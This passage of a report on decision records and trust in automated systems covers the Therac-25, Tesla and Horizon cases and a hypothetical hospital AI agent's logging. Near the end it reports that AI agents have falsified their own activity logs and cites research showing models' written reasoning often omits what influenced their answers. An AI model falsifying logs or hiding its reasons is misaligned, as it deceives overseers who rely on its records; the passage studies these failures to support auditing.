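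The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack rose too high, and pilots had to train for it in a simulator. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the following month, more than half of Americans said they were unlikely to fly on a MAX after hearing about its history. The poll measured stated willingness before most respondents had a chance to fly on the modified plane, and many passengers never check the aircraft type. It also surveyed the public rather than the pilots who had not been told about MCAS, so it doesn't show whether pilots' trust returned.

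### Going back to earlier software on the A320

A recent case shows how useful it is to keep an old version. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026, which said the aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air and 18 passengers and four crew had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

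AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) describes a service report, filed within a week, that attributed the descent to a fault in one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, which help to control pitch and roll. The airline replaced the computer and returned the aircraft to service. This was a sensible repair based on a plausible explanation, but if the inquiry had ended there, thousands of other aircraft would have kept the software that Airbus soon came to suspect.

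Four weeks after the incident, Airbus announced that a large part of the A320 fleet needed a software fix. It warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data used by the flight controls (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). The instruction to airlines, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, was to replace software version L104 on one type of computer with the earlier L103+. European and American regulators made the change compulsory. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported soon afterwards that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed it.

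This was possible without waiting for a full explanation because Airbus could identify the suspect version, airlines could identify the aircraft that had it, and an older version with a long service record was still available. The customers who suspected a problem with Claude Code in March 2026 had much less information, since most of the relevant settings were on Anthropic's side.

The physical cause is still in doubt. *Single event upset*, a page by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, notes that no solar proton storm was in progress in late October and that most specialists suspect a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. The page also misreports the ATSB's conclusion about Flight 72. It says the ATSB considered a particle strike extremely unlikely, but the final report found too little evidence to decide.

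*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) described the link to the software as still a suspicion in May 2026. Particles strike aircraft electronics all the time, so engineers mainly want to know why the newer software version might handle them less well than the older one. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety specialists, was astonished that somebody had got the design right, developed it further and then got it wrong. The discussion also quotes Thales, which makes the computer, as saying that the function in question depended on software outside Thales's responsibility. A change record for such a system has to name the organisation responsible for each part, or investigators may lose time finding out whom to ask.

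The quick return to L103+ is weak evidence of trust. Airlines put the aircraft back into service because regulators allowed it and because parked aircraft earn no revenue.

### Other reasons to trust an aircraft

People had many reasons to trust airliners before any of these events, and most of those reasons have little to do with recorders.

A long safety record is probably the strongest reason for pilots to trust an aircraft. Suppose a pilot flies 800 hours a year for 30 years. At one dive per 28 million flight hours, her chance of experiencing Flight 72's problem would be less than one in a thousand. She would conclude from her own experience that the aircraft was reliable, whether or not the ATSB had solved the case.

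Training gives pilots a different kind of reason for trust, because it lets them practise what to do when automation fails. When the captain of Qantas Flight 72 stopped trusting the rest of the aircraft, he relied on his own flying and the standby instruments. Certification matters to people who never see a cockpit, but it is only as good as the information the regulator receives, and the Boeing 737 MAX had passed it. The value of independent investigation is harder to separate from that of flight recorders. Investigators would have had little more than witness accounts without the recorded data, and the manufacturer would have been left to interpret its own failure if there had been no independent investigators.

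The MAX lost much more public trust than the A330, and recorders cannot explain the difference because all the aircraft in these cases carried them. The missing notice about MCAS is one possible reason. The deaths of 346 people in the MAX crashes are a more obvious one, since nobody died on Flight 72 or on the JetBlue flight.

Brazil could have provided a better comparison. Before the crashes, its regulator had listed MCAS among the differences that 737 MAX pilots had to learn about, so Brazilian pilots knew of a function that most pilots elsewhere did not. Both groups flew the same aircraft, with the same recorders, and heard about the same accidents. Surveying them in early 2019 might have shown how much of the lost trust came from the crashes and how much from learning about MCAS only afterwards.

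## Investigations in medicine, road vehicles and accounting software

AECL, a Canadian company, installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of the patients died. The hospitals had almost nothing like the recordings that aviation accident investigators usually start from, and they went on using the machines after the first burns. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

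### Error messages without a meaning

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the metal parts that shaped the X-rays absorbed much of the beam. A turntable moved the right parts into place for each treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable set for electrons, the metal parts would not be there to weaken it. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software instead, and it apparently left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis.

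When something went wrong, the screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual didn't mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. If the software classed a fault as minor, the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. Such pauses were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. According to Leveson and Turner, an operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her training had left her believing that an overdose was virtually impossible.

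This is strong evidence against a simple version of the claim that unexplained behaviour lowers trust. The operators saw unexplained behaviour every day and came to believe that the machine's faults were harmless. Pressing the key shows only that they relied on the machine, since patients were waiting, but the operator's testimony is about trust.

The operators' experience justified less confidence than they had. The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. No hospital would accept a risk of one overdose in every 170 patients, but even at that rate there would be about a one in twenty chance of treating 500 patients without an overdose. The centre's record therefore couldn't rule out a risk that high.

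### Wrong explanations that restored trust

In June 1985, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. He had no printout of the treatment to check because the printing feature was switched off.

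Seven weeks later, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly stopped during a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator kept resuming the treatment, as standard procedure allowed. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It redesigned that part and told hospitals that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement. In its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however, AECL admitted that it could not be sure of the cause.

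In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. The staff considered several causes and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote that its machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that, given the size of the improvement AECL had claimed, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction."

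Showing operators a cause for the Hamilton accident had helped them trust the machine, but that cause was probably wrong. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely, because the machine's behaviour and the injuries resembled those in a later accident at Yakima. The staff at Yakima were careful, and they investigated and asked the manufacturer, which reassured them. They could not check its answer because they had no record of what the machine had done.

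### Reproducing Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to accept the other values and started the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant a dose either too high or too low.

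The display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. Resuming treatment is sensible when a patient has received too little, so she pressed the key. He had actually received a massive overdose. The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the instruments measuring it, and they gave a low reading. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't learn that something was wrong until he pounded on the door.

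AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electric shock as the cause. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message. Both patients died of their overdoses.

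The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the two of them repeated it until they produced the message. The fault occurred only when the prescription was edited quickly, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce the fault, and succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster.

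The software had a timing error. One part of it read the prescription and began setting the beam, which took about eight seconds because several magnets had to adjust. If the operator changed the letter during that time, another part of the software moved the turntable to match the correction, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

The operator had become a faster typist with practice, which made the machine more dangerous even though it had not been updated. Her months of safe treatments at a slower pace were therefore a poor guide to the risk. An AI system can similarly start to fail because its users have found quicker ways of working with it, and a record of software changes alone would not explain why.

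The same error existed in the Therac-20, where separate circuits kept the beam from switching on. A physicist in Chicago found it there because fuses blew whenever new students started to use the machine. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The blown fuses were annoying, but people could see them, and nobody got hurt.

### What a software audit trail could have added

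Hager succeeded largely because the operator had an excellent memory. Leveson and Turner recommend that manufacturers build in software audit trails from the start and have procedures for analysing incidents whenever they see a hint of danger. They argue that without records of a system's internal state, investigators can't tell whether a sensor gave wrong information, the software gave a wrong command or a mechanical part failed.

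A timestamped log of keystrokes, beam settings and turntable positions would probably have exposed the mismatch after the first accident in Tyler and could have saved the second patient. A log of the dose alone would have made matters worse by preserving the false reading of 6 units. To be useful, the log would have needed measurements from more than one part of the machine.

AECL would also have had to look at the audit trail. The company knew of a lawsuit over the Marietta accident by November 1985 but did not investigate. It had twice found a "cursor up" problem at clinics in 1985, and both times believed it had fixed the problem. Nobody can now establish whether either problem was related to the deaths in Tyler. Leveson and Turner also recommend recording the reasons for design decisions, so that a later engineer doesn't undo a safety feature by accident.

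AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to disable the cursor key. The FDA objected that the notice did not describe the defect or its dangers. In January 1987 another patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different software error. Finding the cause of the Tyler accidents had justified trusting the repair for that fault, but not the whole machine. AECL eventually added hardware protection that did not depend on finding every software error.

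Leveson and Turner also suggest that manufacturers who tell users about safety problems might gain loyalty. This is plausible, but the Therac-25 case can't support it, because AECL did the opposite. Operators got the clearest help from one another, through a group of hospitals that used the machine and compared what they had seen.

### Approving a change before the developer makes it

The FDA examined AECL's changes to the Therac-25 only after a patient had been hurt. It can now review some changes to AI in medical devices years before the developer makes them. The developer describes these changes in a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA considers together with the device. The developer can then make them without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

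The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into three parts. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the FDA regulates the kidney alert as a medical device.

| Part of the plan | What the developer specifies | Example for the kidney alert |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes, and whether all sites or only some will receive them | The alert threshold may move between 0.55 and 0.75 |
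| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release procedure | The new version must find at least 88% of kidney failures in a test set |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of the changes combined | Fewer false alarms, but some missed patients |

If a new version fails its tests, the developer should record the failure and not release that version. In effect, the developer writes much of the change record before the product is finished. This is better than writing it afterwards, when an engineer who wants to release an update may be tempted to choose a test that it passes.

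Under the guidance, developers should also tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the labelling should summarise what changed, how the device now performs and how users will be told about the update, such as through a version history. If the hospital passes this information on, nurses are less likely to use an updated device without knowing it has changed.

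A change can pass every planned test and still cause the problem on the ward. For example, the test set might contain 500 cases of kidney failure, 20 of them in hip patients.

| Patients with kidney failure | Number | Found before the change | Found after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip patients | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| All others | 480 | 432 | 436 |
| Total | 500 | 450 (90%) | 442 (88.4%) |

The new version passes, although it finds only 30% of the failures in hip patients, down from 90%. The FDA expects developers to consider how a change affects different groups of patients, but the plan will cover hip patients only if whoever writes it thinks to include them. Nurses who have watched the alert for a year could suggest groups that an engineer would miss.

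A plan also covers only the changes a developer intends to make, not drift caused by changes in a hospital's patients. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA as stating that guidance documents like this one "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities." An authorised plan still matters in practice, because a developer may need a new submission for any change outside it.

No published study seems to have measured whether these plans affect clinicians' trust. Their main purpose is to let developers improve devices without repeated reviews, and they could achieve that even if clinicians never heard of them.

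### Who was driving?

Most new cars have an *event data recorder*, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. It typically stores the car's speed, whether the driver was braking, how far the accelerator was down and whether people were wearing seat belts. US rules don't require carmakers to fit one, but they set standards for those that do, which is nearly all of them. The recording usually covers the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 the US road-safety regulator adopted a standard for future vehicles that extends this to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second.

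Under US law, the data in the recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and carmakers must ensure that a tool for reading it is on sale. An owner can therefore have the recorder read without the manufacturer's cooperation.

Event data recorders were designed for cars with human drivers, so they can show that the brakes came on without showing whether the driver or an automated system applied them. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver is free to stop watching the road. It requires a separate record of when the system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it and when it made an emergency manoeuvre. The record must also identify the software version in use at the time, which links what the car did to the software's history of changes.

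The regulation applies in Europe and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. It would not cover Tesla's Autopilot either, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it constantly. Yet drivers of such cars can also disagree with the manufacturer about who was in control.

### Crash data that Tesla couldn't find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

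The car compiled a *snapshot*, a package of data that included what its cameras had detected, and sent it to Tesla moments after the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out what followed. Angulo and the Benavides family sued and began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched for the snapshot by the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found nothing, and told them it had never received the complete package, although the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

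In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers, which the police had kept, and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that he found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla had earlier suggested switching the computer on to see what it contained, but he refused because that could have overwritten the evidence.

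The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the data. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably taken action to delete the central copy. Tesla called its failure an honest mistake, and its lawyer told reporters that the company had been "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

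Both sides then used the recovered data to support their case. A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him the road was ending. They also said separate log data would prove that the radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away.

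At 62 miles per hour a car travels about 91 feet per second and needs roughly 160 feet to stop on a dry road with hard braking. A driver warned at 170 feet would have had a tenth of a second to react, which is impossible. At 350 feet he would have had about two seconds. Based on the video alone, a warning on detection would probably have come too late for McGee. If the plaintiffs read the radar log correctly, an earlier warning might have helped, but a radar echo from a stationary object doesn't mean that the software had recognised an obstacle.

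A record of whether Autopilot was on would not have settled the case either, because the driver and the system were each controlling part of the car. Tesla said after the trial that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. No one can know how much of this was due to the missing data, but a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the evidence about the data was prejudicial and that the judge should not have let the jury hear it.

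Judge Bloom upheld the verdict (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The plaintiffs filed their arguments in September 2026, and Curley reported on 9 November that Tesla was still asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The finding of liability is therefore not final, but the delay of five and a half years between the crash and the recovery of the data is not in dispute.

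Not producing the snapshot in 2019, if it was a mistake, also hurt Tesla. Its lawyer told the jury that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" to the company's defence. If Tesla had produced it then, the plaintiffs would have had one less reason to call the company deceitful. greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he couldn't extract the same information from a car today.

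### Horizon and the missing money

Unlike the Therac-25's operators, many of the people who ran British post offices distrusted their software but had to use it. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting and sales system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm, in its branches in 1999. *Subpostmasters* ran most branches. They were self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, many subpostmasters covered it with their own money. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of those cases.

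Horizon contained no AI, and its failures did not physically injure anyone as a radiation machine or a car can. But the first volume of the public inquiry's report, which Sir Wyn Williams published in July 2025, describes bankruptcies, broken families and at least 13 deaths that may have been suicides connected with the scandal.

Some subpostmasters noticed early that something was wrong. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He lost in 2007, was ordered to pay legal costs of about £321,000 and went bankrupt. His calls show that he noticed the problem and distrusted the figures, but this did not help him find the cause.

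Horizon and Fujitsu kept records that could have helped. Horizon held detailed *audit data* in a protected store, including the transactions and other events behind each branch's accounts. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors and thousands of records of individual incidents. Subpostmasters could see only their own branch's reports, and only for a matter of weeks. To see the audit data, the Post Office had to request an extract from Fujitsu, and its contract limited the number of extracts it could get each year without paying more. The Post Office often didn't request the data, even when a subpostmaster disputed a loss.

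In October 2012, a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, lost its connection while a customer was paying a phone bill of £76.09, and Horizon cancelled the payment. The Post Office's usual management data made it look as though the subpostmaster had cancelled it, which he denied. When Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, obtained the audit data, it showed that the system had generated the cancellation itself.

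In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. He found that errors in the Horizon accounting software had caused false shortfalls many times and that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had publicly denied for years that this was possible. Fujitsu's records of what its most privileged users had done were incomplete, so nobody could fully establish how often they had altered accounts.

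Engineers have a legitimate reason for remote access, because they need some way to repair corrupted data. But if the software attached a subpostmaster's branch identity to an unexplained entry, the entry looked like her own work. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and a subpostmaster had to find that evidence in records that belonged to her accuser and its supplier.

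Horizon's audit store also shows the limits of protecting a record against alteration. Digital seals could show that nobody had changed the data after it entered the store, but not that the data was right when it arrived. If a software error created a false shortfall, or an engineer inserted a transaction, the store would preserve it. Extracts could also be misleading even if the store itself was sound. The inquiry heard that some of those Fujitsu prepared in 2010 contained duplicate transactions.

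The Post Office was also an operator, in the sense that it acted on Horizon's output, and it trusted that output far too much. Williams concluded that a number of its employees knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office had told courts for years that the system was reliable and would have had much to lose from finding errors, so it had little reason to examine the audit data it held. Control of the record matters as much as its quality, because the people who had every reason to examine that data couldn't get it.

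Even with full access, a subpostmaster would have needed help understanding the audit data, which was technical. The claimants in *Bates* relied on an expert to interpret both that data and the error logs.

### Four questions about the records

| Case | Was there a record? | Was it accurate? | Who could read it? | Did anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Error codes and a dose display, but no adequate log of the software's internal state | The dose display was badly wrong in the overdoses | Operators saw the codes, but the manuals did not explain them | Operators used the dose reading, which misled them |
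| Benavides v. Tesla | A detailed snapshot of the crash | Both sides relied on it at trial | Tesla, and later the plaintiffs' experts | Only after five and a half years |
| Horizon | Audit data, error logs and incident reports | It was often reliable about what the system had processed, but it could preserve false entries | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request | Seldom to help subpostmasters before they went to court |

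More logging would have helped most in the Therac-25 case. It would have done little for Angulo and the Benavides family, or for most subpostmasters, because the useful data already existed. They needed someone outside the company who could demand that data and understand it.

The Florida Highway Patrol had the Tesla's computers from soon after the crash, but its investigator depended on the manufacturer to read them. Within about two months he took them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data onto a drive and told him it was corrupted.

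## What a decision trail must record and how it is protected

Investigators of the older failures often had to rely on whatever evidence had survived, such as backup tapes, blown fuses and an operator's memory of what she had typed. A hospital that installs an AI agent can decide beforehand what the agent's records will contain and who will hold them.

### One action, field by field

Suppose the hospital with the kidney alert adds an agent to plan blood tests. The agent looks up each patient's kidney score, proposes a time for the next creatinine test and books it once a nurse agrees. On the tenth of the month, it proposes waiting two days before testing a patient recovering from a hip operation. By the time of the test, her kidneys are failing. A decision record for that proposal might look like this.

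| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 06:10 on the 10th, from the ward's scheduling software: plan the next creatinine test for the patient in bed 12 |
| Exact context sent | Everything the model received, word for word, including blood results from the 9th and 10th but not the 8th, which the software had trimmed |
| Model and settings | Dated model version, temperature, reasoning effort and length limit |
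| Instructions | Version 15, with its full text |
| Tool calls | 06:10, looked up the kidney score and received 0.64. 06:32, booked a test for the 12th and received a confirmation |
| Output | "Next creatinine test on the 12th" |
| Approval | A nurse accepted the proposal at 06:31. Her screen showed the date but not the score |
| Result | The test on the 12th showed that creatinine had doubled |

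The exact context the model received is the easiest field to get wrong. The hospital's database holds three blood results for this patient, but the model received only two, and the result from the 8th was missing. An investigator who rebuilt the context from the database would wrongly conclude that the model had received that result and not used it.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes software that logs each tool call before it starts and again when it finishes or fails. If the agent crashes partway through a call, the second entry is missing, so an investigator knows where to look. Yu wants the log to include the details sent with each call, but the paper's short code sample stores only the time, session, action and stage. From those four items, a hospital could tell that its agent had booked a test, but not for whom or for which day.

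The approval field matters because people may approve proposals without checking them. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary clinic where an AI system drafts doctors' notes and follow-up plans, and some patients receive follow-up late. To find out whether the system contributed, the clinic's safety office needs to know how often doctors accepted its suggestions with little editing. If the nurses on the ward accept 99% of the agent's proposals within five seconds, their approval is poor evidence that anybody checked.

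The result comes in two days later, so the software adds it as a new entry under the same request number and leaves the old entry unchanged.

### The matching change record

The decision record shows that the agent was following version 15 of its instructions. The change record for version 15 shows where that version came from.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Version 14 told the agent to test patients the next morning if they scored 0.60 or more. Version 15 says 0.70 or more |
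| Where and when | All wards except intensive care, from 09:00 on the 3rd |
| Reason | Doctors complained about unnecessary blood tests |
| Tests | A trial on 400 past patients, six of whom had had hip operations |
| Objections | On the 1st, a kidney nurse asked for a separate trial on surgical patients. The project lead refused, to avoid a delay |
| Decision | The name of the person who approved the change |
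| Way back | The developer has kept version 14 and can restore it within an hour |

Because the two records are linked, the hospital can start from the patient in bed 12 and find the new threshold and the thin evidence behind it. It can also start from the threshold and find every other patient who scored between 0.60 and 0.70 since the 3rd, all of whom need a blood test today.

Developers often release a change to some users first, so the record also has to show who got it. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable loan to a customer. Months later, the bank's reviewers have to find out which version was running in that customer's app, whether the bank was still testing it on a limited group, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix in between. They write that in many organisations this information is spread across code logs, configuration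 files and emails.

Few change logs have a field for objections. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose one for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Their record would include who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The company would have to write down the challenge before acting, because an objection added later proves only that somebody heard it. They also warn that a record makes people answerable but not accountable unless it can lead to a correction or a penalty.

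Each of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 would have appeared in a different field of the decision trail.

| Change to Claude Code | Field that would have exposed it | What a reader would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Model and settings | Effort drops from high to medium for users who had not chosen a level |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | Exact context sent | After an hour's break, every request carries an order to keep only the latest block of reasoning |
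| Limits on length | Instructions | A new line limits the text between tool calls to 25 words |

A change record alone would not have revealed the deletion fault. Anyone recording the change honestly would have written that the software clears old reasoning once, as Anthropic intended, and only the decision records could have shown otherwise. Those records have to capture what the model received. If they had stored the conversation as the user's program held it, they might also have missed the fault, because the program was instructing Anthropic's servers to discard part of it.

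### Making alterations visible

Someone who comes out badly in a record may want to change it. A *hash function*, written H, helps to expose this. It turns a text of any length into a short code called a *hash*. The same text always gives the same hash, and a text with one character changed gives a different one. In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry depends on the entry itself, r(i), and on the hash of the entry before it:

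h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last two digits as the new hash. The chain starts from an agreed value of 2.

| Entry | Number | Hash as first written | Hash if someone changes 70 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold raised to 70 | 70 | 84 | 74 |
| 2. Patient scores 64, test delayed | 64 | 52 | 82 |
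| 3. Test on the 12th shows kidney failure | 12 | 76 | 86 |

Suppose the engineer later changes 70 to 60 in the first entry to hide that the threshold moved. Anyone who recalculates the first hash gets 74, but the log has 84. If he changes that hash to 74 too, the second entry fails the check, because its hash of 52 was calculated from 84. He would have to recalculate every later hash in the log.

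The toy function is too weak for real use, because changing 70 to 170 would leave its hashes the same. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes. Nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

Even with a strong function, a hash chain can't expose three kinds of dishonesty:

- **An entry that was false when written.** If the engineer wrote 60 on the day he set the threshold to 70, the chain preserves the lie perfectly. Horizon's audit store had the same limitation.
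- **A deleted final entry.** Without entry 3, the log ends at 52, and every remaining hash is correct.
- **A complete rewrite.** If the engineer changes the first entry and recalculates everything after it, the log ends at 86 and passes every check.

The last two problems are solved if the developer sends the hospital the number of entries and the latest hash each evening, here "3 entries, 76". A log that later has two entries or ends at 86 doesn't match. The developer could still remove anything it had added since the previous evening, so sending these values more often limits how much it can hide. To detect a false entry, the hospital needs a second source, such as the laboratory's own log of the bookings it received.

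A framework from IBM ties each of an agent's actions to a chain of cryptographic evidence. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say this makes the logs tamper-proof, but "tamper-evident" would be more accurate, since a chain doesn't stop anyone from altering or destroying a log.

AI agents have falsified their own activity logs, so operators must keep those logs where the agents cannot access them. In the hospital, the software that passes the agent's requests to the booking system could write the log, and the agent would have no permission to open it.

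### Running the action again

Even with the full decision record, an investigator who sends the same context to the same model will often not see it repeat the mistake. Random word choice is only one reason.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose its highest-scoring token, but the scores can vary slightly. Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A provider's servers handle many customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the calculations. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards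 may change.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. He asked a large open model one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens and eight said New York City. After his team rewrote the calculations so that they no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. The reproducible version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a test with a smaller model to do what normally took 26. A customer of a commercial model can't make this change, because only the provider controls the servers.

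Agents vary more, because a small difference in one step can change the steps that follow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency over repeated runs separately from average success, and found that large gains in agents' abilities had brought only small gains in reliability.

The data the agent relied on may also have changed since its decision. If the investigator lets the agent look up the patient again on the 15th, it will find the bad result from the 12th and order a test at once. She has to give it the stored answers from the 10th instead, and keep it away from the live booking system. She also needs the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

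She doesn't need an exact repetition to find the cause. She can run the stored case 100 times with version 14 of the instructions and 100 times with version 15. If the agent proposes a test for the next morning in 97 runs with the old version and 3 with the new one, the new threshold almost certainly caused the delay. If both versions give the same mix of answers, she should look for another cause.

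### The model's own account of its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can be a useful record because it may explain why an agent made its tool calls, which a list of the calls does not. But the model generates the reasoning too, and may leave out factors that influenced its decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old and the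 hints were artificial, but an investigator who relied on that reasoning would usually have missed why the answer changed.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors with access to a model's reasoning detected misbehaviour better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. If a model writes "I'll skip the older results to save time", the investigator has an excellent lead, but a model may also skip those results without mentioning it.

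If the agent's reasoning describes the patient's creatinine as stable, but the log shows that the agent never received the result from the 8th, the log is the better evidence because separate software recorded the agent's inputs and outputs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of designs for fields such as power grids and robotics, makes a similar distinction between stories that merely justify an outcome and explanations that people can test. The investigator can test the agent's account by adding the missing result and running the case again.

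A summary is weaker still, because it can omit something that the full log contains, as happened at Keeper. Some providers no longer show the full reasoning, so customers may have only a summary to store.

### Telling operators about a change

Nurses will never search a hash chain before breakfast, so somebody has to turn the change record into something they can use.

*Fixed versions* avoid the problem for a while. The hospital keeps using one dated version of the model and moves to the next after testing it and telling the staff. This lets the hospital choose when the model changes, but it holds constant only what the version number covers. In the example, the model never changed, and a fixed version would still have received the new instructions. Old versions also miss improvements, and providers eventually withdraw them.

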